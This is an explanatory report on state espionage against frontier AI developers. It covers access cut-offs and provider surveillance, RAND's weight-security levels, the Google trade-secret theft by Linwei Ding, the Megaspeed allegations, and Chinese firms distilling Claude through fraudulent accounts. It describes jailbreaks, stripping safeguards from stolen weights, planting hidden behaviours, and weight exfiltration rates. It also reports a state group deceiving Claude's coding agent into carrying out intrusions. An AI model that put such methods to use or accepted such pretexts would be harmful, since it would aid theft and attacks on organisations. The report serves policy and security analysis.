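# State espionage against frontier AI developers, and the risk that outside users lose access or get weakened models

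## How frontier models are hosted and who controls access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. American examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build leading Chinese models. Almost every other country uses these models over the internet, on a foreign company's computers.

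That arrangement creates two security problems. Foreign intelligence services have a motive to steal the models and the research behind them, because a state that cannot build a frontier model may still be able to run a stolen one. Users outside the producing countries depend on permission that a company or a government can withdraw, delay or narrow. The seriousness of each problem depends on where a model is hosted, who holds it and who controls users' access to it.

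### The basic terms

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft article by two University of Surrey researchers that has not yet been peer reviewed. At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on a consumer hard drive, but running the model takes many expensive chips.

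A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or to a cloud company that rents out computing. Users send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, and nobody can remotely switch off a copy that has already been released. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) makes a comparison with air power that fits this difference quite well. A country that flies from another nation's airfield can lose the use of it, while a country that buys foreign aircraft keeps them but still relies on a foreign partner in the supply chain. A hosted model is like the airfield. An open-weight model is closer to the purchased aircraft, because users keep their copy but may never receive the next generation.

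Developers use training and filters as safeguards to make a model refuse, limit or redirect certain requests, such as a request for working attack code. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Universal jailbreaks work on many kinds of request, while narrow ones work on only a few. The developer of a hosted model can watch for jailbreaks and repair the filters, but anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards by training the model further.

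Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. This transfers some of the other model's ability without access to its weights, so hosting a model only partly protects it from being copied.

### One request, from the user to the data centre and back

Suppose an engineer at a water company in Portugal wants a hosted model to check control software for flaws. Her program sends her request, called the prompt, to the provider's API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model. It also sends a key that identifies her company's account. Encryption hides the prompt from outsiders in transit, but in ordinary service the provider's system must decrypt it into readable text before the model can process it.

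The provider's system then checks whether the key is valid, whether the customer has paid, which country the request seems to come from, and which models the customer may use. A filter may scan the prompt and block it or send it to a different model. If the prompt passes, it goes to a data centre where the chips hold a copy of the weights, and the model produces its answer a few characters at a time. Another filter may check the answer before it goes back to Portugal. The process takes seconds or minutes, and the weights never leave the data centre.

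The developer has the most control over this path. It decides which accounts exist, which countries it serves, what the filters block and which model runs under a given name. It can change any of these without changing anything on the engineer's side.

AI developers usually rent computing from cloud companies. OpenAI rents most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a data set from the research group Epoch AI. Several companies can stand between the chips' owner and the developer. For a data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI recorded a reported plan in which Oracle would lease a cluster of chips and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Google, by contrast, owns the chips, develops the model and also sells cloud services.

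Large cloud companies also sell access directly, through their own APIs for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The Portuguese engineer might therefore have a contract with Amazon and none with Anthropic, in which case Amazon can close her account too. A cloud company could also, in principle, shut down the machines a developer depends on. It would be much stranger for it to alter individual answers, because that would mean tampering with the developer's software.

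A government has authority over companies headquartered in its country and data centres on its soil, so the developer and the data centre may answer to different governments. A government can order a company to stop serving someone, to get a licence before serving them, or to hand over records. An order to any one of the companies involved in delivering a model can be enough to cut off access. When a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, customers who used them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the legal duty fell on the model's supplier. Buying the same American model through a second cloud company therefore protects a customer against a failure of the first, but not against an order to the developer.

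### How concentrated the supply is

Control over access matters because few countries have frontier developers, so a customer who loses access has few alternatives. The usual figures on this concentration come from the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the index's main page, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, first published in April 2026 and updated that August, the United States and China host 90% of the computing power for building and running frontier models, and companies from those two countries have developed "virtually all" of the top-ranked models.

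CNAS took the 90% figure from Epoch AI, which estimated that as of May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of the chips that run AI) and China had 15%. The underlying list covered only an estimated 10–20% of all such clusters as of March 2025, though Epoch AI believed the distribution was broadly representative. It has since retired the list. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate based on customs records, in which 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, and smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total. A combined share of 80% to 90% for the two countries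 seems reasonable, with the United States far ahead.

A map of where AI chips are located probably understates the US government's authority over them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. All five are American companies, and American cloud companies fairly often build data centres abroad. A server in Frankfurt, for example, may be subject to German law even though its owner is subject to US law.

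The ranking of models is based on LMArena, a website where people vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote each. CNAS consulted it in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the same index for the stronger claim that all fifty top-ranked models come from the two countries, but the index's current wording is looser and safer to follow.

The gap between the two countries on this measure is small. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with a score of 1,503, and ByteDance's best model had 1,464, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's yearly survey of AI. On the site's scale, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. This suggests that two countries supply frontier models rather than one. However, votes on everyday answers are weak evidence about long technical work, so they do not establish that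 a Chinese model can fully replace an American one in every job.

### Cutting off and watching

Political scientists had a theory for this kind of situation before hosted models mattered. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that global economic networks tend to develop a few hubs that carry most of the traffic, which gives lasting power to the states with authority over those hubs. These states can cut others off from the network (the chokepoint effect) or learn from what passes through the hubs (the panopticon effect, named after a prison design that lets one guard watch every cell).

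On this account, the state needs both favorable geography and domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies that can compel the companies at the hub. Farrell and Newman used this point to explain a difference between the internet and financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers with one another. The United States and its allies could both monitor financial messaging and cut off access to it, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to give it information without its allies' consent, but it had no institution that would let it demand that another country be removed from the network.

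For a hosted model, the chokepoint effect means that users lose access to the API. In June 2026, the US government used its export control law to make Anthropic seek licences before foreign persons could use two of its models. This suggests that the institution Farrell and Newman found missing for the internet in 2019 now exists, at least in part, for hosted models. Export control law requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology may go to foreign countries or persons, but how far it covers a service that runs on American soil is disputed. China also has export controls and could apply them to its developers' future models.

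The panopticon effect is easier to overlook, and it may be the worse of the two for a government or a defence company. A provider can see a foreign user's prompts, the attached files and the model's answers. It also sees the account, payment details, network address and times of use. When the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself with other software, the contents of the files it opens and the results of the commands it runs also pass through the provider's servers. How long the provider keeps this data and which of its staff may see it depend on its policy and the customer's contract.

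A provider can learn a lot about what its users are doing. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, and attributed the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski's account shows that the company could reconstruct the operation in some detail. The operators had told the model it was doing defensive security testing and had given it an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, including harvesting passwords and sorting stolen data. An American company could see all this of a foreign intelligence operation because the operation ran on its service. A foreign ministry that drafts its negotiating position with the same model leaves a similar record with the provider. The case also suggests that a provider's view has limits, since the group still succeeded in a few intrusions.

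A government that wants to see what a provider sees has to ask the provider or compel it. Farrell and Newman found that the United States can oblige internet companies to hand over information, and this seems to apply directly to providers of hosted models, since a hosted model is an internet service.

A long-standing objection to this argument comes from Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman were answering. They held that networks of this sort have several hubs, that dependence runs both ways, and that it tends to become less lopsided over time as others fill the gaps. The objection has some force for AI. A customer can switch models without waiting for anyone else to switch, whereas a payments network is valuable because other banks use it. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid cut-offs, because a growing share of their income comes from outside the United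 States. Woodward and Rogoyski grant this but point out that the June order overrode that interest. Competition among American developers protects a foreign customer against a decision by one company, but not against a decision by the US government.

The government can also benefit without cutting off access. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the "bargaining advantage" that a position in the network brings, and a credible threat can be enough to gain that advantage. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producing states to attach conditions to continued access, such as limits on technology cooperation with China, and they report that the United Arab Emirates has already accepted such terms.

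### Four ways to lose access

"Losing access" covers several quite different events, and the defence against one may be useless against another.

In a full cut-off, the customer's account closes or the model is withdrawn, and any software the customer has built on the service stops working, perhaps in the middle of a task. A company can cause a cut-off by leaving a country, and a government can order one. A full cut-off does the most immediate damage, but it is also the most visible disruption, so the customer knows to switch to an alternative.

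A delay means that outside users get the same model later than others do. The harm depends on how fast models improve, and in computer security they have improved very fast. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company network as the best one from eighteen months earlier. A delay of a few weeks may be tolerable, but a defender who was always eighteen months behind the attackers would be using a much less capable model.

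When a model is restricted to approved customers, a company or a government keeps a list of the organisations that may use it, often called trusted partners, and the restriction has no end date. Approval may depend on a customer's security record, its nationality or its government's foreign policy. Outsiders may be unable to tell for months whether a model is restricted or only delayed, because a provider that opens it to a few partners first may or may not intend to open it to everyone later.

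A weakened version is a model or service that the provider has deliberately made less capable for some users than its best version. The provider can serve a smaller model under the same name, allow less computing time for each answer, or set filters that block whole subjects for ordinary accounts but not approved ones. Safeguards that apply equally to every customer do not count, but if some customers are exempt from them, the others have a weakened version, whatever the reason.

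Only this last kind can happen without the user knowing. The engineer in Portugal sees only the answers, and a slightly worse answer looks much like a good one. To detect a change, her company would have to run the same tests repeatedly from accounts in more than one country. Even then, it would struggle to tell a deliberate downgrade from a routine update or an overloaded server.

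## Why states try to steal frontier AI, and the Google theft case

Customers can't access a hosted model's weights, which stay in a data centre, so a government that wants a copy has to break in or get help from an insider. It could have several motives, some more convincing than others. China already has developers close to the American frontier, but most other countries lack both the developers and the chips, so a theft that would be worthwhile for one government might be nearly useless to another.

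### What a state would gain

A finished copy of a frontier model is worth stealing because running a model costs far less than training one. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in a report on protecting model weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At that price, $78 million would buy nearly 12 trillion words of output. Both models are now old and prices have changed, but running a model is still much cheaper than training one.

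Still, money alone seems a weak motive for a large state. Gemini Ultra cost about as much as a couple of modern fighter aircraft. Time, chips and experienced people are harder to buy. RAND points out that to reproduce a model's weights, a developer needs the computing power, training data and improved methods that went into the original. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough computing power to run the copy and the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), which they may be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

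A stolen copy loses value quickly, though. The developer may release a better model within months, and to train a successor the thief would need the same resources it would have needed to train the stolen model. Any government can also download a strong open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, for free. The thief therefore gains only the difference in ability between the best open-weight model and the best model whose weights a developer keeps private.

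That difference matters most for a second use of stolen weights, which is running the model without the provider's filters or monitoring. RAND considers this kind of abuse entirely practical. The hackers whom Anthropic caught using its coding agent in 2025 would have left no record with the company if they had been running their own copy. An intelligence service may value that privacy more than the saved training cost. An open-weight model offers the same privacy, so the motive for theft is strongest where developers withhold abilities, such as advanced hacking, that no open-weight model yet has.

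A state may also want to know what a rival can do. It rarely needs the weights for this. Internal test results, a release plan or a conversation with a well-placed engineer might be enough, and anybody with an account can test a released model. Stolen weights would help it assess unreleased models, and would let it search for jailbreaks in private before trying them on the hosted version.

Research methods are probably more valuable to steal than a finished model for a country with its own developers. A stolen model stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft, whereas a better way of training, or of making thousands of chips work together, improves every model the thief builds afterwards. Stealing a method also leaves less evidence, because an outsider would struggle to tell whether a rival who suddenly trains models more efficiently copied the method or worked it out independently.

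Sabotage differs from the other motives because the attacker has to change data or systems, not just read them. An intruder could corrupt training data, plant a hidden behaviour in a model or delete work. RAND acknowledges that developers must protect a model's integrity and availability but leaves both outside its analysis. In peacetime the motive looks weaker than the others, since an intelligence service that damages a developer's systems risks revealing access it could have used to copy quietly for years. None of the public cases described below involves sabotage.

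### Weights, methods, chip designs and people

The weights are the most valuable thing to steal, but RAND gives two reasons why they are also among the easier things to guard. First, the file is very large, so copying it takes time and produces traffic that a defender can spot. Second, staff use the weights constantly, but hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. A developer can therefore put the weights behind an interface that runs the model on request without exposing the weights themselves.

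Neither protection works for methods. An architecture is a small amount of information that an engineer can memorize, and many people need to know it, including the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run faster. Source code is larger but still tiny compared with the weights. Training data is less exclusive, because developers often collect it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers.

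Chip designs are harder to use. A thief with the full plans for Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), would still need a factory that could make it. The engineering around the chips is easier to transfer. Frontier training requires thousands of chips to work on one job without waiting for each other or failing together, and a good way of doing this can work, at least in part, on other companies' chips.

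Employees' knowledge is the hardest thing to control, both legally and technically. Engineers often change jobs and take their skills with them. A company can forbid them to take documents, but it cannot make them forget how a system works, and courts have to decide afterwards whether an engineer took documents or relied on memory.

### RAND's model of attackers and defences

RAND's report has become the usual reference for how well a developer can protect its weights. It sorts attackers into five classes, each with a corresponding security level: amateurs, professionals looking for an easy target, criminal syndicates and insiders, ordinary operations by the leading state hacking services, and those services' top-priority operations. A developer at level 3 should be able to stop a criminal syndicate or a typical insider, and one at level 5 should have a fair chance against a state that has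 made the theft a national priority.

The split between the top two classes is useful because "protected against states" can mean two very different things. A hacking service that tries a developer as one of hundreds of targets may give up. The same service under orders to steal one particular model can spend years on it, recruit staff, and compromise suppliers as well as the developer.

The report's evidence is mostly expert judgement. Its team interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The team drew on these interviews and existing research to list urgent measures. It thought developers could put most of them in place within about a year, and found that the industry had not fully adopted them in 2024. The measures include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cutting the number of people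 with access, running a programme to detect disloyal or compromised staff, and hiring outsiders to imitate a serious attacker. The hardest measure was confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data protected even while a program is using it.

Stopping the most capable states would take much more. RAND suggested physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, completely isolated networks for training and research, and purpose-built hardware that returns a model's answers but never its weights. Banks already guard encryption keys with similar devices. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model against the strongest attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. Part of the difficulty is commercial, because a developer earns its income by keeping the model online for customers,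 who could not reach an isolated one.

Developers' later statements are consistent with this. The security standard that Anthropic applied to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, among others, but it expressly excluded state programmes that target the company specifically. Outsiders have little means of checking Anthropic's account of its own defences, because publishing the details would help attackers. The admission still carries some weight, since a company has no commercial reason to understate its security.

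Frontier model weights have already leaked at least once with no sign of state involvement. RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The size of the weights helps a defender because a larger file takes longer to steal, which gives the developer more time to notice. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each is a 1-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second. At the slower speed, Kimi K3, which is 2.8 terabytes, would take about 259 days.

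The thief can cut the 93 days to about 46 by rounding each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality. Someone with physical access to the machines can bypass the network and carry the weights out on a drive, which is one reason to limit who has that access.

A limit must also leave room for the answers that customers pay for. An English word with its space takes about six bytes, so 1 megabit a second carries roughly 20,000 words a second. If each answer appears at 20 words a second, that serves about a thousand customers at once. A service producing a million answers at once would need around 1 gigabit a second, and at that speed the whole file could be stolen in a little over two hours. A single limit for an entire company would therefore do very little to slow a thief. The developer has to set one for each group of machines that holds a copy of the file, so that a thief who wants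 to go faster must break into many groups at once.

None of this protects a method. A page of text is about 3,000 bytes and can be sent in about a fortieth of a second at 1 megabit a second. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop the model from answering anyone. The best-documented theft from a frontier developer was of this kind of information, which takes up little data.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

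Google hired Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that lets large numbers of chips run AI jobs efficiently in Google's data centres, and his job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about those data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded those documents to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied material into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

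Accounts of how much Ding uploaded differ because some count documents and others count pages or screenshots. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They said 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets, according to the trial report of The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business. The uploads also included 4,374 screenshots. If each screenshot took up a megabyte, a 1-megabit-per-second connection could upload them all in about ten hours, and Ding spread his uploads over nearly a year.

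He took trade secrets about AI infrastructure, not a model. The indictment sorted them into seven categories, which covered the detailed specifications of Google's TPU chips, the machines that house them, Google's systems for Nvidia-type graphics chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. A company needs this knowledge to build a facility for training frontier models. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

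Ding was also looking for work in China, and had been in touch with a recruiter there since August 2020. In May 2022, the month of his first uploads, he spoke to the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young data security company. Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer in June at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. According to The Wire China's account of messages shown at the trial, the chairman asked him in August to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library and whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered that the rules covered the documents, but not a person's knowledge after they had left the job. He was still employed at Google, and had been copying documents that, by his own account, the rules covered.

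He spent five months in China from late October 2022 and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had left Rongshu and founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to sell software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. In November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A few days later he circulated a company document that referred to Google's computing platform and contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

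### How Google found out

Google's systems logged file transfers and compared where employees logged in with where they had scanned their badges. Yet the company noticed nothing until 2 December 2023, when Ding uploaded another batch of files while he was in China.

A Google investigator questioned Ding by video on 8 December. Ding said he had kept the files as a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case, according to testimony reported by The Wire China. Three weeks later Google received a tip about the pitch in Beijing. Its staff searched the older logs only after the tip, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. They also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China. By then Ding had resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7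 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

Google took nineteen months to discover Ding's first upload, even though it has more money for security than almost any other company. RAND's scheme places an insider like Ding in the middle category of attackers, below any state. The logs contained enough evidence to expose him much earlier, so the weak point seems to have been that nobody examined them until he drew attention to himself. A more careful insider, who avoided public appearances like Ding's on stage in Beijing, might have gone unnoticed even longer.

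### The verdict and its partial reversal

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secret. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15. The Department of Justice's announcement the next day, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, called this the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI. In the announcement, a senior FBI official said Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government".

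On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft counts in place. Articles from the first half of 2026 that describe him as a convicted spy are now out of date.

Unlike theft of trade secrets, economic espionage requires that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The government need not have ordered the theft. Ding's lawyers argued early in the case that the charge required a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, but Chhabria rejected this, Courthouse News reported. The espionage counts failed on the test of intent or knowledge, which is easier for prosecutors to meet.

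Prosecutors did have evidence of dealings with the Chinese state. Ding had discussed an investment with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai. He also applied to a government-backed talent programme, which offers money and other support to people who bring expertise to China. In his application, he wrote that his product would help the country's computing infrastructure reach an international level. Zhisuan's list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a think tank under the industry ministry. In an internal memo from December 2023, Zhisuan planned sales to government agencies and universities.

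Ding's dealings with state bodies dated from autumn 2023, after the thefts that prosecutors had put to the jury, which took place between May 2022 and April 2023. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors answered that a jury could reasonably believe Ding had planned to work with state bodies from the start. They also argued that the uploads and his December 2023 download of the files to his own laptop were parts of one continuing crime. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

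The acquittal therefore depended partly on how prosecutors had framed their case, and did not amount to a finding that Ding never meant to serve the Chinese state. But the judge was also sceptical about the later evidence. He wrote in his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. On the judge's reading, Ding had by late 2023 merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

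It is also unclear how much of the material reached anyone else. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents, but they alleged that he recorded a video of himself explaining Google's technology as if it were his own product, that he shared the video with the investment firm behind the Beijing event, and that an executive there watched it. His lawyers described the files as personal notes and said that preparing a start-up while employed elsewhere was common in Silicon Valley. Neither the jury nor the judge accepted these arguments as a defense to the theft charges.

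On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google a little over $189,000 for its losses. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* also reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts it at $2,500. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, which Chhabria thought far too light for what he called a "brazen effort to steal Google's property". The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

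The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes that without the espionage counts this is a serious but ordinary theft case. That seems legally right, but the distinction matters less to a developer's security staff, because a state that recruits an engineer would want the same documents and could get them the same way.

### The wider record of intrusions

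No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. In February 2026 Google said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed groups, although it had seen attempts to copy models through their answers. CrowdStrike published figures on state-sponsored intrusions the same year, but they cover the whole technology sector, of which frontier developers are a small part. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such intrusions.

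Google's statement deserves some weight, since few organisations are better placed to notice. But it covers only what Google detected, and the Ding case suggests that detection can come long after a theft. Successful espionage also leaves little public record, because governments often keep discoveries secret to avoid revealing how they made them, and companies dislike admitting losses. The public cases therefore probably over-represent careless insiders. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had behaved more blatantly than others by openly marketing the technology he was accused of stealing.

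On this evidence, theft by employees is an established danger. Theft of weights by a state is plausible, but nobody has publicly documented a case. A developer cannot wait for one before protecting its weights, because it could not undo the theft. But the lack of a documented case is a good reason to distrust confident claims that foreign intelligence services already hold the leading American models.

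### The Megaspeed allegations

In late October 2026 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that US intelligence agencies believed a Chinese businesswoman named Alice Huang was an asset of China's Ministry of State Security. Her alleged task was to gather information about Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who is not related to her. According to Outlook India's *Jensen Huang Row*, US officials thought the effort might have been meant to learn about advanced American chips and to push Nvidia towards supporting wider Chinese access to them.

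Alice Huang was managing director of Megaspeed from March to November 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. The Singapore company buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, including to Chinese firms such as Alibaba. US rules restricted exporting the chips to China but did not ban renting computing power from data centres elsewhere.

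Separately, US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed helped move restricted chips into China, and Singapore's police opened their own inquiry. Trade records show that a sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion worth of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, a large sum for a little-known business. American officials who visited a Malaysian data centre found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target of a spy*. The unopened boxes are suspicious but don't show where the equipment was going. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer and says that inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia confirmed there was none. Nvidia's own inquiry found no evidence of diversion, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To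 Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026).

The spying allegation has much less public evidence behind it than the chip investigation. It rests on what unnamed officials told reporters about secret intelligence, and nobody has published the underlying evidence. China's foreign ministry calls it a smear. Officials reportedly do not believe that Jensen Huang knew of any intelligence work. On 8 November he told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife, but he did not say with whom. Articles that treat an affair with Alice Huang as fact therefore go beyond his statement.

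Nvidia's board has opened an independent inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him. The company says it has no reason to believe that anyone compromised its trade secrets or US national security, and that regional customers such as Megaspeed receive only ordinary business information. If the allegation is true, the operation was meant at least partly to influence a decision about exports, and that decision could bring China more computing power than any stolen chip design.

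## Copying and using models through ordinary accounts

A government can benefit from a hosted model without a spy inside the developer by using an account, often under a false name or through a middleman. A company whose products the government will later use can do the same. A rival developer can distil the model, and an intelligence service can use it in its own operations. In both cases the provider may not notice that anything is wrong.

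### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The copier's staff write questions or have a program produce thousands of variations on a few templates. They send the questions to the teacher through its API, save each answer with its question, and train the student on the pairs.

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the next word in the teacher's saved answer is "therefore", and the student gave it a probability of 0.1. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 2.3. The training program then adjusts the student's weights slightly to make "therefore" more likely in that position. If the probability eventually rises to 0.6, the error falls to about 0.5. Over millions of such steps, the student learns to write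 much as the teacher would, including on questions similar but not identical to the saved ones.

A developer that distils its own model can train the new model on the probabilities the original assigns to every possible next token. An outsider normally sees only the finished text, which carries less information per answer, so the outsider needs more answers.

Copiers can also use the teacher as a grader. In this form of reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to the same question, the teacher scores each one against a list of criteria, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This doesn't tie the student to the teacher's wording, and because judging an answer is often easier than producing one, the student could in principle overtake the teacher at some tasks. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing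 their data*, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress in February 2026 that Chinese developers were combining these techniques by generating training data, cleaning it on a large scale and then training the student to prefer better answers.

Developers routinely and legitimately distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

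### What the student gets

The student model learns to imitate the teacher on the kinds of question the copier asked. DeepSeek demonstrated this kind of copying in January 2025, using its own model R1 as the teacher. It trained several smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's answers and other examples. One of these, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, then scored 72.6% on a difficult school mathematics contest, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same model by trial and reward without a teacher.

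Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher model's weights or architecture, or the methods that produced them. It also doesn't transfer the data-centre engineering that Linwei Ding took from Google, so a developer copying a model this way still needs its own chips and people who can run them. The student model must already have learned most of its general knowledge in its own expensive training. A weak student tends to reproduce the teacher's style more readily than its ability.

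The choice of questions matters because each answer covers little. A million answers about recipes and holidays would barely improve a model's ability to repair a large program. The most useful answers show how the teacher worked through a hard problem, so developers often hide part of that reasoning. Google usually gives users only a summary of Gemini's internal reasoning, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

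The volume of answers matters too, but answers are cheap. A copier who collected 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, would get 32 billion tokens for $480,000. If the answers were ten times as long, the bill would still be under $5 million, a small fraction of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. The copier would also have to pay to train the student model.

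### Anthropic's February 2026 account

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its ban on copying.

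| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Published grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
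| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek received most of the attention, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths. DeepSeek's small campaign may still have been well targeted, because it had Claude grade answers and write out step-by-step reasoning, which are more useful per exchange than ordinary conversation. Anthropic also saw requests for harmless-sounding alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and thought DeepSeek probably wanted to use the answers to train its own models to steer users away from those subjects.

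The MiniMax campaign is the best evidence that a copier valued what it was getting. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Most of this access came through resellers, which buy or fake large numbers of accounts and sell access to people the provider won't serve. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with unrelated requests from other customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

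That arrangement makes the numbers harder to interpret. Anthropic said it had high confidence in each attribution, partly because other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. But it published neither the request data nor its method of separating a developer's traffic from that of a reseller's other customers. The identification of the three companies seems fairly strong, since request data that leads to named employees is hard to explain any other way, but the exact number of exchanges is less reliable.

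### Google's report and the White House memorandum

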